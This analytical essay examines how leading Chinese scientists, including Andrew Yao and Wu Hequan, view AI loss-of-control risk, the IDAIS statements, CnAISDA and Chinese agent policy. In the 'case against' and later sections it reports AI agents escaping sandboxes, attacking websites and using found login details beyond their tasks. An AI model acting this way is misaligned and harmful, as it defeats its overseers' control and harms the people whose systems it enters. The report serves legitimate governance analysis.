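*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes Yao as one of the most outspoken Chinese voices on severe AI risks. At the World AI Conference in 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than people. "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said, adding that there was "absolutely no question about it". He thought the destruction might come from the nature of the machines or from malicious people.

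Yao cannot know this with such certainty. A more powerful species is dangerous to others, but whether it destroys them also depends on what it wants and what they can do to stop it.

Yao's later explanations are more careful. He told Jin (2025), in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, that AGI was arriving faster than expected and that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms. He also said that people everywhere could live better with AI if they governed its safety well.

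Much of his concern is about misuse. In December 2025, he warned that people could use language models to help make harmful DNA sequences (Sun and Zhao, 2025, *Scientists Discuss Future of Science and AI*). He proposed combining biology with cryptography so that screeners could check DNA for danger while protecting private information. By July 2026, he was dividing the risks of advanced AI into misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion", which presumably means that people who rely on AI think less well for themselves.

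### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yao's most sustained work on loss of control has been with foreign scientists. In October 2023 he convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS) with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who teaches at Tsinghua. Zhang is a foreign member of the CAE, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Each of the five meetings so far has ended with a statement.

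The table draws on the Oxford text in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), Tsinghua AIR's copy of the London text, and the organisers' summaries in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

| Meeting | What the signatories added |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | A warning of "serious risk" that future AI may escape human control; compulsory registration of powerful models; immediate shutdown of any system that crosses a red line; a third of AI research budgets for safety |
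| Beijing, March 2024 | A list of red lines: no AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | International agreements and institutions for AI emergencies; fuller safety guarantees from developers; research on how to verify what developers and states claim |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Evidence that some existing systems can undermine their creators' control and tend to do so; a call for AI that is safe by design |
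| London, April 2026 | A warning that within a year people with few resources would gain some cyberattack abilities that only states had possessed; measures against biological misuse |

The Oxford signatories called AI safety a "global public good" before the Venice meeting, although the organisers presented Venice as the meeting that did so. The larger change came in Shanghai, where signatories pointed to deception by AI systems already in use. Earlier signatories had mostly treated loss of control as a future danger. In London, the signatories turned to attacks by criminals and terrorists, and mentioned loss of control only as one of the future risks.

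Yao signed all five statements. Zhang probably did too, although the published lists conflict. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* names him among the Venice signatories, but IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* leaves him out. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names both men as London signatories.

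Gao Wen, Zhang Bo, Zheng Nanning and Dai Qionghai do not appear in the lists for the first four meetings, but some of their associates do. Huang Tiejun signed in Beijing, and the head of RealAI, Zhang Bo's company, signed in Beijing and Shanghai. The statements are therefore evidence that two members of the academies are deeply worried, but not that the academies as a whole are. The five statements are also not five independent judgements, because many of the same people wrote and signed them.

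### CnAISDA

The dialogues also helped produce the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Several Chinese experts wanted a counterpart to the government AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced in November 2023, and they launched CnAISDA at a summit in Paris in February 2025. Singer and colleagues name Yao as one of the people who built it, along with the policy scholar Xue Lan, the former diplomat Fu Ying and Zeng Yi of the CAS Institute of Automation. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, co-hosted the launch.

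CnAISDA is a network of eight existing bodies, including Tsinghua, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Shanghai AI Laboratory. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff or budget for it. By comparison, Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and came to employ more than 100 people. CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad, and it did not seem designed to test models itself. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese, which suits its two audiences.

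A month later an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, confirmed that CnAISDA's founders had government support. The government may value CnAISDA mainly as a way to be represented at international meetings. Singer and colleagues thought so, but they also judged that the experts' own concern about catastrophe was genuine.

The association has since taken more interest in testing. At a closed meeting in Shanghai in July 2026, Yao presented his Tsinghua team's work on safety benchmarks and automated evaluation to more than 70 participants, according to Tsinghua Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). He argued that trust depends on open methods, shared standards and tests that others can repeat. But the work is his university team's, and Chinese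 companies are not obliged to submit their models to CnAISDA.

### The case against

Some sceptics deny that machines will soon become capable enough to escape human control. Gao, Huang and their colleagues cited scientists who thought that existing methods were fundamentally flawed, or that autonomous intelligence would take several decades. Pan Yunhe's estimate in 2016 was longer, at least 60 years.

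These claims are about timing, and later progress has weakened them. The London signatories wrote in 2026 that advanced systems finish programming work in hours that would take expert teams weeks. In two years, the systems had gone from well below the level of experts with doctorates to above it at answering open-ended biology questions and solving laboratory problems. This does not prove that AGI will arrive on a particular date, but even if it were a long way off, that would be no reason to think it would be easy to control.

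Dai Qionghai raised a different objection in July 2025, claiming that language models cannot make decisions autonomously. The behaviour of AI agents in 2026 is a good test of this claim. Hu Dingkun describes an incident on 20 September in which an OpenAI agent in training had to find out who wrote a blog post. When its search tool found nothing, the agent tried Google and Bing, but the system blocked both. The agent then found a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the open internet, and connected to another company's chatbot.

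Nobody told the agent to leave the sandbox, so if Dai meant that a language model cannot choose its own course of action, he was wrong, at least about models that can use tools. He may have meant that a model cannot choose its own ultimate purpose. The incident does not refute that, because people had set the agent's task. But even if that is true, a machine can do serious damage while pursuing a purpose that somebody else gave it.

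The same reply applies to the idea that AI is harmless because it has no desires or real understanding. The agent did not have to resent its confinement, because the sandbox was an obstacle to finding a name.

A better objection is that people can switch AI off, as they did in September. OpenAI's monitoring system raised its highest alert within 12 minutes, and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later and ended the training task after two and a half hours. Gao, Huang and their colleagues had recommended much the same combination of restricted permissions, monitoring and outside intervention. The restriction failed, but monitoring and intervention worked. In the terms of Tsinghua's glossary, the system stopped following its rules, but people kept the ability to manage it.

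Other agents got further. Researchers at Transluce, an AI research company, found that OpenAI's agents had tried and failed to break into the US Department of Education's website during the summer. In July, OpenAI had paused training for the first time, after an agent attacked Hugging Face, an AI company. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at over 10%. He considered the risk from current models low but worried about superintelligence produced by self-improvement, which is also the concern behind Zheng's warning and Zhang Bo's fears. Successful shutdowns in 2026 are therefore good evidence about today's agents but weak evidence about systems that understand their monitors better than the monitors understand them.

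### What is actually impossible

Yao himself has made some claims about what is "not possible" for AI. In a July 2026 lecture, reported in *姚期智：如果未来5-10年量子AI登场，人类将获得全新的认知工具* (胡, 2026), he said that however much data AI has, it is still a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It therefore cannot solve the halting problem, which is to decide for every program whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Yao thought knowing such limits was essential for governing AI safely.

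The limit also applies to the people guarding AI. No checker can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will ever delete a certain file. If one could, it could also tell whether any program P stops. It would only need to check a new program that runs P in a sealed simulation and then deletes the file, because the new program deletes the file only if P stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell whether every possible program stops.

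Engineers can still prove properties of particular programs, or stop a program after a fixed time. The halting problem also does not make AI harmless, because a machine can deceive people or disable a power grid without solving that problem.

Yao's other example was encryption. He said some systems, such as ElGamal, a method of sending messages that only the intended recipient can read, provably resist attack by any computer, including AI. The proof assumes that a certain mathematical problem is hard, but a large quantum computer could solve it. Quantum key distribution, which he also mentioned, relies on the laws of physics instead. However, encryption does not stop attackers who can get in without breaking it. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent used login details it had found online to take data from a website belonging to the US Department of Commerce.

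## Rules, accountability and international cooperation

Academicians who call for AI governance may mean any of four kinds of measure. A rule that an AI system must not copy itself, for example, could take all four forms. A company can adopt it as an ethical principle, but would face few consequences for breaking it. The legislature can make it law, so that a regulator can punish violations. Engineers can make it a technical limit by denying the system the access it needs to start a copy. Governments can also agree on it with one another, but an agreement restrains companies only when each country enforces it at home.

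### From principles to law

In his 2018 lecture to the standing committee of the National People's Congress, Tan said China's lawmaking and risk management for AI were "relatively lagging". He asked for research on legislation, new laws, and an open and transparent system of supervision.

The reasons he gave the lawmakers for regulation were mostly economic. He feared that the lack of rules would hold back the industry, and warned about an investment bubble and dependence on foreign chips. He listed "loss of control over security" among possible social problems, alongside loss of privacy and of moral standards. But he called the idea that robots would rule the world within 30 years a misconception, and wanted scientists to calm the public's "panic towards AI".

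Tan also asked whether an AI system could be a legal person. A committee of the European Parliament had proposed the status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, and Saudi Arabia had given a robot citizenship. He left the question open in 2018, but in a 2021 paper on AI ethics, he and his co-authors (张, 张 and 谭) argued that legal responsibility depends on free will rather than on what a thing can do, and that AI, having no free will, is a tool. Free will is a doubtful test, since a company is a legal person without having any. A better reason to deny AI legal personhood is that if software could be liable for its own mistakes, its maker could avoid liability, and the software would have no money to pay damages.

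Tan and his co-authors supported the government's policy of "inclusive and prudent" regulation. A rule in force since 2020 bars officials from simply banning a new technology or leaving it unsupervised. Within that policy, the three wanted companies and research institutes to set up ethics committees. They also wanted a law on self-driving cars and research into when the state should require audits of algorithms.

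Part of this has happened. In October 2023 the science ministry and nine other departments required institutions doing AI research in ethically sensitive fields to have ethics committees of at least seven members, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*. Outside experts must also review some highly autonomous systems before development begins. These rules closely resemble the 2021 paper, but Tan and his co-authors cited a 2020 book by Guo Rui for the idea.

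The government published draft measures specifically on AI ethics in August 2025. CAS was one of the issuing bodies, according to CSET's English translation, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). China Daily (2026) reported that by June 2026 the government had launched a pilot programme for ethics reviews in some provinces. CAS took part as a state organisation, so its involvement is little evidence of how much its academicians contributed.

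China's technical standards can be far more precise than its ethical principles, but the precise ones deal mainly with dangers other than those of the most advanced models. One example is a draft standard from October 2023, described by Concordia AI. A company offering generative AI would check 4,000 items of its training data by hand, and at least 96% would have to pass. It would also put 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers would have to pass. The 31 dangers on the checklist included discrimination and content that violates "socialist core values". Tan's proposals contain no comparable pass mark for controllability.

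### Limits on AI agents

Wu Hequan gave more practical advice, about AI agents, in an interview with China Economic Times. China Daily published excerpts on 1 March 2026. Wu considers agents useful because they learn from practice and can draw on databases, apps and other models, but he thinks the same abilities create three risks.

The first risk is that agents have no effective way to check what they have learned, so they easily absorb false information and reason badly from it. When several work together, they may also make conflicting decisions or compete for resources. The second risk is that an agent may overstep its authority and act without approval. Liability is then very hard to establish, because the fault may lie in the model's training, its tools, its memory or a vague instruction from the user. The third risk is hacking. An attacker who takes over an agent can use every tool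 the agent can reach, and agents often have access to private data.

Wu's main remedy is a system of permissions. An agent could answer simple queries freely but would face strict limits on anything involving money or privacy. He also wants complete logs of its decisions, tool use and memory changes. He advises users to start an agent on simple, low-risk tasks and extend its authority as they come to trust it. They can also require it to propose a plan and leave the decision to them. Wu wants agents to communicate through common protocols, and he wants regulations to set the limits of their permissions and specify how they obtain consent to use personal data.

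Paying a household's electricity bill shows how these remedies fit together:

1. The agent opens the customer's account with read-only access and finds that 412 yuan is due on 20 March. It needs no approval for this.
2. It drafts a payment, giving the supplier's name and account number, the amount and the date. Its access to the bank allows it to draft payments but not to send them.
3. The customer compares the draft with the bill and approves it. The bank releases that one payment, and any change to the amount or account number cancels the approval.
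4. The bank records each step in a log that the agent cannot edit.

It matters that the bank enforces the limit, because if the only barrier is an instruction to ask first, the agent may misread it or a hacker may rewrite it. The bank's check is the kind of external restraint that Fang Binxing recommends, applied to software.

Approval works less well against false information. Suppose a criminal sends a forged bill with the right name and amount but the criminal's own account number. The agent copies the number into its draft, and the customer, who has never memorised the supplier's number, approves the payment. The bank could catch the fraud by checking who owns the account.

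Gradual authorisation depends on how much a good record proves. An agent that gets one payment in 20 wrong has about a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of making twelve correct monthly payments in a row. Its chance of a perfect record would fall below 5% only after 59 payments, or nearly five years. A cap on the size of each payment protects the customer from the first day. These figures assume that the agent behaves the same way when it has more power, which Gao Wen and his colleagues doubted in 2021.

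A bank's logs can record exactly what an agent did, but the agent's written account of its reasons may not match what caused its decision. Dai Qionghai acknowledged the underlying problem in July 2025, saying it was hard to explain how deep-learning models work inside, according to China Daily's *Experts sharpen focus on new frontiers of AI* (2025).

In May 2026, two months after Wu's interview, China's internet regulator and other bodies issued guidelines on agents. Developers must improve at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should have the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). This is close to Wu's advice, but he was probably not the source, since Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found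 the same demand for a final human decision in an official framework from September 2025. Wu's contribution was to explain how it might work in practice.

### Finding somebody to hold responsible

In *Asia turns a new leaf in its AI ascent*, Li (April 2026) reported three more proposals from a CAE academician surnamed Zhang: clear labels on AI-generated content, a way to trace every agent to an accountable body, and a ban on unrestricted self-replication. The academician may be Zhang Ya-Qin, a foreign member of the CAE, but the surname is very common.

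China already had standards for labelling AI-generated content when Zhang spoke. Zhang was concerned that about 65% of online content now comes from AI and that developers train new models on it, which creates a harmful feedback loop. The figure is hard to check because much AI-written text carries no label. Labels would help honest developers filter their training data, but fraudsters can remove them.

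Wang Xiaoyun, a CAS academician, has suggested using provable security methods from cryptography to establish whether images and videos are authentic. A digital signature, for example, can show that a news agency issued a photograph and that nobody has altered it since, although the lack of a signature does not prove that a photograph is fake.

Tracing an agent to its operator would solve only part of the liability problem Wu Hequan raises. Suppose an agent with permission to pay bills sends 41,200 yuan instead of 412.00 because it missed a decimal point that the supplier's website displayed badly. Investigators could use the log to establish what happened and the registration to identify the operator, but legal rules would still be needed to divide the loss among the developer, the supplier and the customer.

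Samm Sacks of New America, an American think tank, wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that speakers at the World AI Conference in July 2026 were still debating whether agents should have legal status and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers. If AI is a tool, as Tan and his co-authors argue, an identity number is useful only if it can be traced to a person or a company. Tracing is difficult with open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Chinese developers promote these models partly by arguing that security teams can inspect them.

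The scope of the proposed ban on self-replication depends on how regulators define "unrestricted". Ordinary cloud software starts extra copies of itself when demand rises, and companies rely on this, so regulators would have to forbid copying without permission or beyond a fixed number of copies. Enforcing the law only after copying has begun might be too late. If every copy made another each hour, one would become 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, within a day. Computing power would run out well before that, so the most useful restriction is on the machines and accounts that an agent can use.

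Such restrictions can fail. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, bypassed the closed environment in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it, The Straits Times reported.

### Speaking for China abroad

Wu Zhaohui has represented China at a higher level than any of the other academicians, so it is hard to tell which opinions are his own. He was a vice minister when he gave each of the speeches below, which are described in CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*, RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) and a summary by the China Development Research Foundation (2024).

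| Speech | Main subject | What he said about risk |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, June 2023 | Joining human and machine intelligence; ChatGPT as the start of an industrial revolution | New forms such as "superintelligence" would be increasingly disruptive; a brief mention of "challenges" at the end |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | International cooperation on AI safety | Governments should set up tests based on levels of risk and keep AI under human control |
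| China Development Forum, March 2024 | The government's record and AI's benefits for the economy | False information, misuse and emotional dependence; AI may surpass people in some fields and threaten their common interests |

At Bletchley in November 2023, Wu was presenting the government's position, so the change since June does not prove that he had changed his mind. On 18 October, Xi had announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's main statement on the subject. Its text, which Concordia AI quotes, contains both of Wu's demands in nearly the same words. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* attributes a third demand, more say for developing countries, to the whole delegation.

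His own ideas are easier to identify in the points he repeated across speeches. In June 2023 and again in March 2024, he described a future world with four parts: people, physical things, intelligent machines and virtual information. This is a researcher's view of AI, and it fits his interest in connecting brains with computers.

It is harder to tell whether the 2024 remark about machines surpassing people expressed a personal concern. It may have, because it went further than what he had said at Bletchley, but he made it in a speech about the government's work, and officials may have drafted the speech.

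China, 27 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which supports shared research and dialogue but has no means of enforcement. Academicians disagree about what cooperation should involve. When Tan called for "shared global governance" in 2018, he mainly proposed that China sell affordable AI products to poorer countries in Asia, Africa and South America. Andrew Yao and the other IDAIS signatories want red lines that apply to every developer.

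Sixteen Chinese scientific associations combined the two approaches in April 2026, according to *Chinese groups call for global AI governance framework* (Jiang, 2026). They asked for more help for developing countries and for an AI body under the United Nations, both of which were already government policy. They also called safety a "bottom-line requirement" and gave loss of control, self-replication and "autonomous escape" as examples of systemic risks.

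One of the sixteen was the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, which Dai Qionghai chaired in 2025, but its inclusion is weak evidence of his own views. Speaking as chairman that July, he dismissed fears that AI would replace people at work and, according to China Daily, talked about sensors, robots and competition rather than rules.

### What reached policy

In his July 2026 speech calling for measures against loss of control, Xi also asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response systems, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the American research institute MIRI. Rebecca Arcesati, a China specialist, wrote in the DigiChina forum that the speech contained Xi's first known reference to losing control of AI specifically. In January he had applied the phrase to future technologies in general.

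Zheng Nanning had briefed the Politburo 15 months earlier, but he may not deserve the credit. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) cites the scholar Yiyi Lu, who wrote that leaders use these sessions not only to learn but also to send signals to lower officials and build consensus. The Politburo may have invited Zheng because it had already decided to take the subject more seriously.

The government had also encountered the idea through other sources. In July 2023, three months before the first IDAIS meeting, China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

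In September 2024 China's internet regulator oversaw the first version of the safety framework, which acknowledged that AI might one day copy itself and seek power. IDAIS signatories had named both as red lines in Beijing six months earlier. The timing suggests that they may have influenced the framework, but foreign researchers had discussed the same dangers for years.

The second version of the framework, from September 2025, came from a large group of laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. It recommends "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for emergencies. The framework is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn it into technical standards quickly. After the first version, the standards body took only four months to draft a plan of the standards the framework would need.

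Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argued in the DigiChina forum that Chinese officials saw the safety of general-purpose models as a distant concern when Chinese models lagged behind. Now that these models are close to the world's best, she argued, China needs to address shared fears if it wants to lead. If she is right, the academicians' years of warnings mattered less than the progress of Chinese companies.

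It is also unclear how closely Xi's concern matches the scientists'. Arcesati pointed to an essay, published in the party's main theoretical journal the day before his speech, in which human control included preserving people's judgement and power in general. She did not think the speech showed that China's leaders share the international safety community's worries about AI with the wrong goals.

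Two months later, Beijing dismissed American calls to slow AI development while warning that the technology threatened China's political, economic and social stability (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). The minister of state security set out six main risks, including one to the security of the political regime. He also named American models as a danger to China's critical infrastructure, which gives Beijing an obvious reason not to slow its own development of AI.

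Few of the academicians had asked China to slow down, so the refusal was not much of a defeat for them. Tan wanted laws that would help the industry grow, and Wu Hequan wants limits that let people use agents safely. A harder test is whether China has adopted the measures that Yao and the other signatories requested at Oxford in 2023, such as compulsory registration of powerful models. Concordia AI noted at the time that China already registered algorithms and reviewed their security, but did not focus on the dangers of the most advanced models. In July 2026 Lu still described the requirements for general-purpose models as modest.

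The public record for the 2017 plan includes a ministry's commission to the CAE and a list of research topics to compare. No comparable public record connects an academician to Xi's words on loss of control. The academicians' clearest claim is that they raised the subject early. Gao Wen and his co-authors discussed loss of control in a CAE study three years before the regulator's first framework, so officials who wanted to plan for it already had a Chinese argument to draw on.
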